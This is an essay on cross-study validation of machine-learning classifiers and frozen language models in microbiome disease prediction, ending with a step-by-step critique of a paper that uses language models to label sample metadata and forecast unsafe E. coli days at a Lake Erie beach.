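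A separate classifier predicted from the bacteria which study a sample came from. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 15 studies, was 0.77, while guessing would score below 0.1. The cancer classifiers could therefore have used the same differences between studies, though this result doesn't prove that they did. Zhang and colleagues also tried methods designed to make classifiers less dependent on the study, but none beat ordinary LightGBM.

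The predicted probabilities also became less accurate. Their mean squared error, known as the *Brier score*, rose from 0.145 on the random split to 0.197 on held-out studies. Always predicting 50% would give 0.25. A good AUROC does not guarantee accurate probabilities, which a doctor needs when acting on a predicted risk of 30%.

### A larger fall in Alzheimer's disease

Transfer was much worse in a similar test on Alzheimer's disease (Chakravarthy, 2026, *Cross-cohort generalization limitations in gut microbiome-based Alzheimer’s disease classifiers*). The test included 401 people in four groups of patients and healthy controls. The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression when trained and tested within one group, and when trained on the other three groups and tested on that one.

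| Test group | People | Trained within the group | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 86 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| China, 2019 | 60 | 0.996 | 0.812 |
| China, 2020 | 171 | 0.890 | 0.679 |
| Kazakhstan, 2022 | 84 | 0.737 | 0.609 |
| Mean | | 0.822 | 0.652 |

LightGBM's average fell from 0.774 to 0.641. A shortage of training data cannot explain the losses, because the other three groups together always had more people than the test group. The groups are small, though, and for each classifier only the drops in the 2019 and 2020 groups were clearly larger than zero.

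The 0.996 in the 2019 group is suspiciously high. Chakravarthy shuffled the diagnoses 1,000 times and never got a result that high, which rules out luck. But if the laboratory had handled the patients' samples differently from the controls', the classifier could have learned that difference, and shuffling would not reveal it. Chakravarthy accepts this possibility.

The groups differed in several ways at once. The Kazakh team used a different sequencing machine and read format, and the teams did not all diagnose Alzheimer's by the same criteria. For eight genera of bacteria, a higher level consistently raised the probability of Alzheimer's predicted by logistic regression in one group and lowered it in another, which suggests concept shift. Two standard methods for removing differences between laboratories changed the average AUROC by at most 0.007.

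The reason the colorectal cancer classifiers transferred better is unclear. Zhang and colleagues had up to 14 studies to train on while Chakravarthy had three, and Zhang's sequencing method gives more detail about the bacteria. The link between gut bacteria and disease may also be stronger for a cancer of the gut.

### The cross-study matrix

Leave-one-study-out testing gives one score per test study, but it does not show which training studies helped. Bernau, Riester and colleagues (2014) introduced a more detailed approach in *Cross-study validation for the assessment of prediction algorithms*. They trained on each of eight breast cancer datasets alone and tested on each of the others. The scores form a square table with a row for each training study and a column for each test study. Ordinary cross-validation within a dataset gave inflated scores for every algorithm and ranked the algorithms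 differently from cross-study validation. A method chosen by its score within one study may therefore not be the best one for other studies.

Here is an invented matrix for three studies. The diagonal comes from cross-validation within each study.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

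A and B transfer well to each other. C has the best score on its own patients, so its data are not simply noisy, but it transfers poorly to and from the other two. A researcher should check whether C used a different definition of the disease or measured something else. *Bayesian nonparametric cross-study validation of prediction methods* (2015) formalises this inspection with a statistical model that groups similar studies and identifies outliers.

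### Three designs for frozen models

For a trained classifier, "cross-study" means training on some studies and testing on another. A frozen model does not train on any of them, and researchers who test one use the term for three different designs.

The simplest method is to use the same zero-shot prompt on several studies. This measures how much performance varies, but no information from one study is used in another. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on four reviews published after the models' training cutoffs. The models found 83.6% of the relevant papers on average, with a spread of 17 points across prompts, models and reviews.

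Some of the variation between studies is sampling error. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, three models screened papers for five reviews and found between 77% and 100% of the eligible ones. But one review had only 20 eligible papers. A model that misses two of them finds 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 70% to 97%.

In another design, the researcher takes the in-context examples from one study, the *source study*, and scores the model's labels for items from a different one, the *target study*. *Predicting Microbial Ontology and Pathogen Risk from Environmental Metadata* (2025) uses this design.

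The remaining design is to tune a prompt or decision threshold on one study and use it on another. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) reports that prompts chosen for their average score in one setting often fail in another, and proposes choosing the prompt with the best worst-case score instead. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) cites similar findings. Many prompts are never tested this way. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* describes a prompt refined for a single review and says the prompt still needs testing on others.

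A tuned prompt's precision can fall sharply when the share of positive cases changes, even if the model labels each class as well as before. Suppose the model accepts 95% of relevant abstracts and 10% of irrelevant ones. If half of the abstracts are relevant, about 90% of those it accepts are relevant. If only 1% are relevant, the figure is about 9%.

*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* selected prompts using 800 abstracts, half of them relevant. The best precision on these was 0.927. On 119,695 abstracts from realistic searches, the chosen combinations of model and prompt still found 76% to 100% of the relevant ones, but their precision was between 0.004 and 0.096.

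The AUROC alone cannot show whether a threshold tuned on one study transfers to another. If a model gives every patient in the new study a probability 0.2 lower than it would have given a similar patient in the old one, the AUROC stays the same because the ranking of patients does, but a threshold of 0.5 will miss many more cases.

Xue, Godneva and colleagues (2026) use "zero-shot" differently in *TaxoMFM*, for a specialised microbiome model trained on labelled samples from other studies. They excluded the target study from both general and task-specific training, which is a strict way to hold out a study. The AUROC for colorectal cancer was 0.838 on the unseen study and 0.953 on their standard split, although the two test sets also contain different patients.

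### What the examples added

With examples from another study, a high score alone does not prove that anything transferred. The researcher needs three scores on the same target items:

- A(0,t) is the zero-shot accuracy on target study t.
- A(s,t) is the accuracy on t with examples from source study s.
- A(t,t) is the accuracy on t with examples from t itself, which must be separate from the scored items.

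The difference A(s,t) − A(0,t) is what the foreign examples added. The difference A(t,t) − A(s,t) is what was lost because they were foreign. In these three invented cases, A(s,t) is always 0.85:

| Case | A(0,t) | A(s,t) | A(t,t) | Added by foreign examples | Lost because they were foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
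| 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.94 | −0.05 | 0.09 |

In case 1, the examples made no difference, and the model could already do the task. The foreign examples helped only in case 2, where they helped nearly as much as local ones. In case 3, they made the model perform worse than it did without examples.

Examples from a different dataset have both helped and hurt models' performance. *Enhancing Cross-task Transfer of Large Language Models via Activation Steering* (2025) reports that examples from an easy set of science questions could improve answers to a harder set of the same kind. French examples generally helped with Spanish questions, but English examples could hurt performance in Japanese. Studies that share a disease and a measurement method are presumably more like the pairs where examples helped, but researchers have to test this for each pair of studies.

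Even a real gain may come from seeing the labels and answer format rather than from learning the source study's rule. The zero-shot prompt should therefore specify the labels and the format. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) keeps the instruction fixed and varies only the examples. The shuffled-label test described earlier can also help distinguish these explanations.

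A paper's title does not reliably show which of the three scores it reports. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) covers several domains, but its examples come from the same dataset as the test items, so its few-shot scores are A(t,t).

Both few-shot scores should come from prompts with the same number of examples and the same mix of labels. Researchers should also repeat the test with several random draws of examples. Suppose five draws from the source study changed accuracy by +6, +1, −2, +4 and +1 points. The average gain is 2 points, but a single draw could have shown a loss of 2 or a gain of 6.

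With several studies, these scores form a matrix like that of Bernau and colleagues, with an extra row for zero-shot prompts. For six studies with 200 scored items each and five draws of examples, the full matrix takes 37,200 queries at one item per query. A smaller version draws the foreign examples from the other five studies pooled together. This few-shot form of leave-one-study-out testing takes 13,200 queries but does not show which source studies helped.

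### Conditions for a fair comparison

The studies need to use the same labels and define them the same way. The colorectal cancer collection included people with adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhang and colleagues excluded these people from both the cancer and the healthy group. If one study had counted them as healthy and another had excluded them, some of the apparent loss in transfer would have come from the difference in labelling.

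No person or sample should appear in both the source and the target. This can be hard to check, because archives often hold the same samples under different names. Zhang and colleagues examined 58 outside resources as possible extra test sets. Eighteen were samples they already had, processed with different software, and none of the 58 met all their requirements.

Researchers who make a claim about future studies should use examples that are older than the target items. Otherwise the examples may reflect diagnostic rules or equipment that did not exist when the target study took place. Leave-one-study-out testing usually breaks this condition because it takes each study as the target in turn, including the oldest. Researchers can separately report results for the pairs in which the source study is older than the target study.

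All preprocessing must be chosen without looking at the target study. Chakravarthy first listed 396 genera that were common in at least one group, including the groups later used for testing. When the list was based only on the training groups, the AUROCs for held-out groups changed by at most 0.066. But LightGBM's AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.44 when it was trained on the Kazakh group alone and tested on the Chinese group from 2020. The same rule applies when choosing which bacteria to name in a frozen model's prompt and how to round their amounts.

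Finally, the researcher should test whether the model has already been exposed to each study. If the model has memorised the target study, A(0,t) will be too high and the foreign examples will seem to add little. Examples from the target study might also help the model recognise the file and recall other rows, which would raise A(t,t) and exaggerate the loss from using foreign examples.

### What to expect in a new study

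An average over several studies says little about how a model will perform in the next one. Suppose a frozen model has AUROCs of 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.66 on six studies. The mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation, *s*, is 0.096. With *k* studies, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is

> mean ± *t* × *s* / √*k*,

where *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom and is 2.57 for six studies. This gives 0.71 to 0.91.

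That interval describes the average over all similar studies. A hospital that wants to use the model needs a *prediction interval*, which describes the likely score in one new study:

> mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*).

Here it runs from 0.54 to 1.08, capped at 1 because an AUROC cannot be higher. In the next study, the model could perform anywhere from barely better than guessing to nearly perfectly.

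Testing more studies would not remove this uncertainty. With 20 studies and the same mean and spread, the confidence interval would shrink to 0.77–0.85, but the prediction interval would still start at about 0.60, because a better estimate of the average does not reduce the real differences between studies.

*Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* (Snell, Ensor and colleagues, 2017) describes a more rigorous formula, which separates real differences between studies from the sampling error within each one and uses *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. If each of the six studies had 50 ill and 50 healthy people, the lower limit would be about 0.55, almost the same as before.

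They also recommend converting each AUROC to ln(AUROC/(1 − AUROC)) before calculating the interval, then converting its limits back. AUROCs are often skewed because they cannot exceed 1, and the conversion usually corrects this. With the simple formula, the conversion changes the interval to 0.44–0.97. Six studies are too few to show which scale fits better, but on either scale the model might be of little use in the next study.

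Prediction intervals are already used for older kinds of medical prediction. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* reports them for heart disease risk scores. They are less common in machine learning. Zhang and colleagues give an interval of 0.782 to 0.874 for LightGBM on held-out studies and note that it is not a prediction for new studies. Its width implies a prediction interval of very roughly 0.63 to 1. The worst of their 13 studies scored 0.693.

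Prediction intervals based on few studies are rough and can be too narrow, so Cochrane's *New methods apply to meta-analysis*, guidance from the organisation that publishes many of medicine's systematic reviews, urges caution. The calculation also assumes that the new study resembles those already tested. Six studies from large university hospitals would not support a prediction for a rural clinic, even if their scores were similar. Parmigiani recommends setting the criteria for including studies before the analysis, so that nobody can improve the result by leaving out the study that scored 0.66.

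## A published cross-study claim checked step by step

*Predicting Microbial Ontology and Pathogen Risk from Environmental Metadata*, a July 2025 workshop paper by Hyunwoo Yoo and Gail Rosen of Drexel University, claims that frozen models can label microbiome samples across studies. The paper suits these checks because it includes its prompts.

### The design and the claim

Sequencing the DNA in a sample is expensive, and some archives hold only *metadata*, such as the material sampled and the place. Yoo and Rosen asked whether frozen models could classify samples from metadata alone. One task was to assign samples to a category of the Earth Microbiome Project Ontology, a standard list of environments. Its third level, EMPO 3, has labels such as "Animal (saline)". The other was to predict whether lake water at a beach contained too much of the bacterium *E. coli*.

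The first task used two studies from Qiita, a public archive. Study 1728 has 17 samples from asphalt and from nearby soil and water. Study 15573 has 27 samples, mostly from Caribbean corals, sponges and algae. The models first labelled the samples in each study without examples, then labelled those in study 15573 with all 17 samples from study 1728 as in-context examples. The baseline was a random forest trained on one study and tested on the other. Because this design keeps source and target separate, the few-shot scores are what the previous section called A(s,t).

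GPT-4o and Grok-3 scored 0.96 on the Caribbean study, and three models had perfect scores on the asphalt study. The random forest scored 0.11 and 0.47 on the same two studies. Yoo and Rosen conclude that language models outperform conventional classifiers on this task and generalise across studies. They also ran an ablation, which many such papers omit.

The paper does not list the individual answers, so the error counts below are reconstructions from its rounded scores, label totals and prompts. The baselines and intervals calculated from these counts are also reconstructions.

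### One mistake, five times

Five of the eight language-model results on the Caribbean study are identical, with an accuracy of 0.96 (26 of 27 samples correct), macro precision of 0.69, macro recall of 0.75 and macro F1 of 0.71.

The macro scores show which mistake the model made. The study has 17 samples labelled "Animal (saline)", six "Plant (saline)", three "Solid (non-saline)" and one "Aqueous (saline)". Suppose a model calls the one aqueous sample "Solid (non-saline)" and gets everything else right. Its precision is 1 for animals and plants, 3/4 for solids and 0 for the aqueous class, which averages 0.69. Its recall is 0 for the aqueous class and 1 for the other three, which averages 0.75. No other single error gives both averages.

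The prompt shows which sample this was. Many of its 27 rows are exact copies of one another, and only nine are distinct:

| Sample type | Habitat field | Place | Samples | Label (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coral | Animal-associated habitat | US Virgin Islands | 7 | Animal (saline) |
| Coral | Animal-associated habitat | Aruba | 4 | Animal (saline) |
| Sponge | Animal-associated habitat | US Virgin Islands | 5 | Animal (saline) |
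| Hydrozoans | Animal-associated habitat | Aruba | 1 | Animal (saline) |
| Turf algae | Coral reef | US Virgin Islands | 3 | Plant (saline) |
| Turf algae | Coral reef | Aruba | 1 | Plant (saline) |
| Mangrove leaf | Plant-associated habitat | US Virgin Islands | 2 | Plant (saline) |
| Control swab | Research facility | US Virgin Islands | 3 | Solid (non-saline) |
| Boat hull | Man-made feature | US Virgin Islands | 1 | Aqueous (saline) |

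By elimination, the aqueous sample is the boat hull. Calling a boat hull solid is understandable, especially as the prompt offered no label for a solid surface in salt water.

The 95% Wilson interval for 26 out of 27 runs from 0.82 to 0.99. This is too narrow because it treats copies of the same input as independent samples. Counting each distinct input once gives eight out of nine, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.98. The asphalt study has only four distinct inputs: filtered water, water with a culture broth, soil and asphalt. Four out of four gives a lower limit of 0.51.

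Copies also distort the comparison between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.85 without examples, labelling 23 of 27 samples correctly. Its macro scores would fit exactly if it labelled the boat hull correctly but called the four turf-algae samples "Aqueous (saline)". If so, GPT-4o and Claude each mislabelled one kind of sample, and Claude scored 11 points lower because the study contained four samples of turf algae and only one of a boat hull.

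### What the input gives away

All 17 animal samples have "animal-associated habitat" in one field, and most name the animal in two others, as in "coral" and "coral metagenome". A very short rule can therefore do the task:

> If the row contains "animal", answer "Animal (saline)". If it contains "plant" or "algae", answer "Plant (saline)". Otherwise answer "Solid (non-saline)".

This rule gets 26 of 27 right and makes the same mistake about the boat hull. For the asphalt study, a rule that answers "Aqueous" when the row contains "water" and "Solid" otherwise gets all 17 right. These rules were written with the rows in view, so they are not a fair baseline, but they show how little the task requires.

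A curator filling in missing EMPO labels in an archive can legitimately use these fields, but a high score then shows only that a model can translate one description of a sample into another. It is little evidence that the model can predict biological properties missing from the metadata.

Yoo and Rosen's ablation supports the same conclusion. They asked four models to predict the scientific name, such as "sponge metagenome", for the Caribbean samples. Every model got all 27 right when the input included the sample type, and 11 right when it didn't. For most rows, the sample type is nearly a copy of the answer, though Yoo and Rosen describe it as a critical contextual cue.

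The size of the drop depends partly on which label the models happened to guess. The scores after the ablation are exactly what they would be if all four models had labelled every animal sample "sponge metagenome". Without the sample type, the seven corals and five sponges from the Virgin Islands have identical inputs, so the models could only guess. If they had guessed "coral metagenome" instead, they would have got 17 right.

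The paper has no such ablation for EMPO 3. The ablation would have to remove the sample type, scientific name and habitat together, since each can reveal the label. Only three distinct inputs would then remain, and even someone who knew the most common label for each could get at most 20 of the 27 right.

A later version, *Interpretable Metadata-Based Microbial Risk Prediction Using Large Language Models* (December 2025), adds an ablation of environmental features such as rainfall, turbidity and temperature. Its abstract describes the models' performance as "competitive", a more modest claim than the July version's. Neither version appears to have a published reply.

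### A baseline that could not win

The random forest could only assign labels it had seen in training. The asphalt study has two labels, "Solid (non-saline)" and "Aqueous (non-saline)", and only the first occurs in the Caribbean study, where it applies to three of the 27 samples. The random forest's accuracy therefore could not exceed 3 out of 27, or 0.11, which is what it scored. Its macro scores are consistent with it having labelled every sample "Solid (non-saline)".

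In the other direction, the shared label covers ten of the 17 asphalt-study samples, so the highest possible accuracy was 0.59. The random forest got eight right, probably the eight asphalt samples, which share the entry "anthropogenic environmental material" with the Caribbean control swabs. If so, even the random forest transferred something from one study to the other.

The frozen models did not have this handicap, because the prompts for the Caribbean study list its four labels. The comparison supports the practical point that a language model can use a label without being given examples of it, while an ordinary classifier cannot. It does not show that language models generalise better from one study to another. Testing that would require training the random forest on data from enough studies to cover all the labels.

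### What the asphalt examples added

GPT-4o and Grok-3 scored 0.96 both with and without the asphalt examples. Adding the examples gave Claude three more correct answers overall, apparently because it then got the four turf-algae samples right but the boat hull wrong. Llama 4 rose from 16 correct to all 27, an improvement that Yoo and Rosen highlight.

This jump is the paper's best evidence that foreign examples helped a model, but the examples are very unlikely to have taught Llama the rule, because they contain no animals, no plants and nothing from the sea. They may have shown it how to read the table or lay out its answers. The paper reports one run per condition for this task, so the jump could also be partly luck. Repeating both conditions, and adding a third with examples of the same layout but shuffled labels, would help separate these explanations.

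There is also no score with examples from the Caribbean study itself, so the loss from using examples from outside that study is unknown. It could hardly be large for models that already got 26 of 27 right.

### Unsafe days at one beach

The *E. coli* task is harder and more informative because no field contains the answer. The data cover 56 days in 2005 and 61 in 2006 at Huntington Beach, on Lake Erie in Ohio. Each row gives the date, water temperature, turbidity (cloudiness), wave height, change in lake level and recent rainfall. These inputs are legitimate because a beach manager can have them the same morning, whereas a laboratory needs about a day to measure *E. coli*.

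The paper gives no baseline for the yes-or-no version of this task, but the published scores are enough to work out how many days were in each class. For 2005, every model's accuracy, precision and recall fit a split of 39 and 17 days. For 2006, the split is 38 and 23. The scores do not show which class was larger, but *Models for Predicting Recreational Water Quality at Lake Erie Beaches* (Francy, Darner and Bertke, 2006), a US Geological Survey (USGS) report, gives a median for 2005 far below the paper's limit. "Safe" was therefore the more common label that year, and presumably in 2006 too. Always answering "safe" would be right on 70% of days in 2005 and 62% in 2006.

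The table shows the reconstructed results for 2005, first without examples and then with the 2006 days as examples.

| Model | Correct days, of 56 | Unsafe days found, of 17 | False alarms, of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 → 46 | 11 → 9 | 8 → 2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 45 → 42 | 9 → 10 | 3 → 7 |
| Grok-3 | 43 → 45 | 13 → 8 | 9 → 2 |
| Llama 4 | 40 → 42 | 9 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44 → 44 | 10 → 7 | 5 → 2 |
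| *Average* | *42.8 → 43.8* | *10.4 → 8.6* | *6.6 → 3.8* |
| Always "safe" | 39 | 0 | 0 |

The models' answers clearly contained some useful information. When given examples, GPT-4o flagged nine of the 17 unsafe days and only two of the 39 safe ones, which random flagging would almost never do. But none of the ten results for 2005 is significantly better than always answering "safe" in terms of accuracy, the measure the paper emphasises. GPT-4o with examples comes closest, with a McNemar *p*-value of 0.065.

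With the examples, the models classified one more day correctly out of 56 on average, though individual models ranged from three fewer to four more. The examples also made the models less likely to flag a day as unsafe, so they missed more of the unsafe days, which could easily be worse for swimmers.

Yoo and Rosen describe this set-up as a realistic use of the previous year's data, but the examples come from the following year. The 2006 test may have used examples from an earlier year, but the paper does not state which year they came from. Only two models have 2006 scores both with and without examples. With examples, Claude's score fell from 43 correct days to 42, and Grok-3's rose from 43 to 47.

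The printed prompts also contain data from the whole season. A model labelling a day in May is given the water's cloudiness in August, and could simply flag the cloudiest days of the year, which a beach manager could not do in May. The method section describes labelling one sample at a time, so a reader without the published prompts could miss this.

Yoo and Rosen repeated the zero-shot test ten times for each model. The text says these runs used 2005, but the table's caption says 2006, and the accuracies are all multiples of 1/61. Only 30 of the 50 runs gave usable answers, including three from Llama 4 and one from Gemini. Llama appeared to lead for 2006 with 74% in a single run, but that lead largely disappears in the repeats, where every model averaged between 69% and 71%.

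A better comparison would be with the forecasts already in use. Francy and colleagues fitted a regression to data from Huntington for 2000–2004 and tested it on 50 days in 2005. It correctly predicted four of the eight unsafe days and was right on 82% or 88% of all days, depending on how they used its output. The method then in use, which relied on the previous day's *E. coli* measurement, predicted none of them. These figures are not directly comparable with those of the language models, because USGS used a limit of 235 colony-forming units per 100 ml of water and Yoo and Rosen mention 126. A comparison using the same limit and days would show whether a frozen model can replace several years of local measurements.

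### Could the models have remembered the beach?

Yoo and Rosen cite Francy, Brady and Zimmerman's *Data for multiple linear regression models for estimating Escherichia coli*, which the USGS released publicly in September 2021, as the source of the beach data. All the models came out in 2024 or later, and each row has an exact date that could help a model recall it. Yoo and Rosen do not report a memorisation probe or say whether web search was off.

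The study's results give some evidence against word-for-word recall. It also tested the models on the actual *E. coli* concentration for each day of 2006. Without examples, the three models that gave usable answers did no better than repeating the average concentration, and Claude did far worse. A model that could recite the file would have done well. The models might still remember something less exact, such as which weeks had high concentrations.

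General knowledge is a more likely explanation for the zero-shot results. *Interpretability Versus Accuracy*, a study of farm water, cites research from several US regions and types of water in which *E. coli* rose with turbidity and rainfall. *Turbidity and streamflow as real-time indicators of microbial risk for aquatic recreators* found that turbidity alone was enough to estimate the risk of exceeding the limit at two river sites. A model trained on such papers could flag rainy days with cloudy water at a beach that is not in its training data.

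Three probes would test for memory of the file:

- Run the feature completion test on the *E. coli* concentrations. With no exact match in 117 days, the 95% upper limit on the share of values the model can recite this way would be 2.5%.
- Run the row completion test on the same file.
- Remove the dates, or move them all by the same number of years, and repeat the classification. A fall in accuracy would suggest recall, although removing the dates also hides the season.

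The third probe would be easy to add. The same research group removed the date and time from data on irrigation water in *Identifying Physiochemical Variables important to LLM Prediction of Coliform Bacteria Presence* (Kiyani, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), and Llama 4 still reached 80% accuracy when given examples.

The first probe needs newer data as a control. *Regression models developed to estimate Escherichia coli concentrations* (Senior, Zarr and Gyves, 2025) provides measurements from four Pennsylvania stream sites. They were released in August 2025, after all the language models in the paper checked here had come out. Some of the underlying records may have been public earlier, and testing newer models would require newer measurements.

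Memorisation matters much less for the Qiita samples. It would hardly have raised the models' scores, because they could read most of those labels from the input.

### A study that would settle the claim

The beach task is the better starting point for a new study because its input does not contain the answer and data are plentiful. Results from one beach cannot support a claim about other sites. In *Nowcasting Beach Advisories at Ohio Lake Erie Beaches* (2007), Francy and Darner tested regressions at three beaches in a new season. Two of the regressions predicted correctly on about 82% of days. The third did so on 61%, fewer than the 75% achieved by using the previous day's measurement.

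USGS later built models for dozens of beaches and checked 42 of them against 2012, a year it had not used to build them. A test of frozen models could follow the same plan, with each beach as a separate study. The test season should come after the models' training cutoffs. Each prompt should contain one day and state the limit for *E. coli*, which the published yes-or-no prompt does not do. Every model would label every day under the three conditions from the previous section:

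1. without examples;
2. with examples from an earlier season at a different beach;
3. with the same number of examples, and the same share of unsafe days, from an earlier season at the same beach.

The baselines should include always answering "safe", the previous day's measurement, a cut-off on turbidity alone and a regression trained on the same examples. The results should give the unsafe days found and the false alarms at each beach, with a prediction interval for a new beach.

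The test also needs enough days to detect a small gain. Suppose adding examples changes whether the model is right on 15% of days, with a net gain of one day in 56, as in 2005. Detecting that gain with 80% power would take about 3,700 days, or roughly one season at 42 beaches, and more if results from the same beach are correlated.

The EMPO task needs many more studies, preferably chosen by a rule fixed in advance, and at least two curators to check labels like the boat hull's. Under the same 15% assumption, a test would need about 470 distinct inputs to detect a five-point advantage over a keyword rule. The two published studies have 13 in total, so at that rate the test would need about 70 studies. The test should include studies that describe similar samples in different words, because a language model ought to do better than a keyword rule on those.

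### What the paper does support

Yoo and Rosen show that several frozen models can turn ordinary sample descriptions from two small studies into standard ontology labels without labelled examples. An ordinary classifier trained on a study with different labels cannot do this. The models could save curators time in archives where people describe samples inconsistently, if someone checks unusual cases.

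The beach results support a narrower conclusion than the abstract's claim of generalisation "across sites". Without any local data, the models found between nine and 13 of the 17 unsafe days in 2005, with three to nine false alarms. This could be useful at a beach with no past measurements, if the models perform as well at other beaches and beat a simple turbidity rule. Examples helped most clearly when the models estimated concentrations for 2006. Without examples, Claude did much worse than predicting the average. With them, it explained 39% of the variation, compared with 33% for a random forest, probably because the examples showed the usual range of values. Claude's lead over the random forest, based on 61 days at one beach, is too small to show that it would do better elsewhere.
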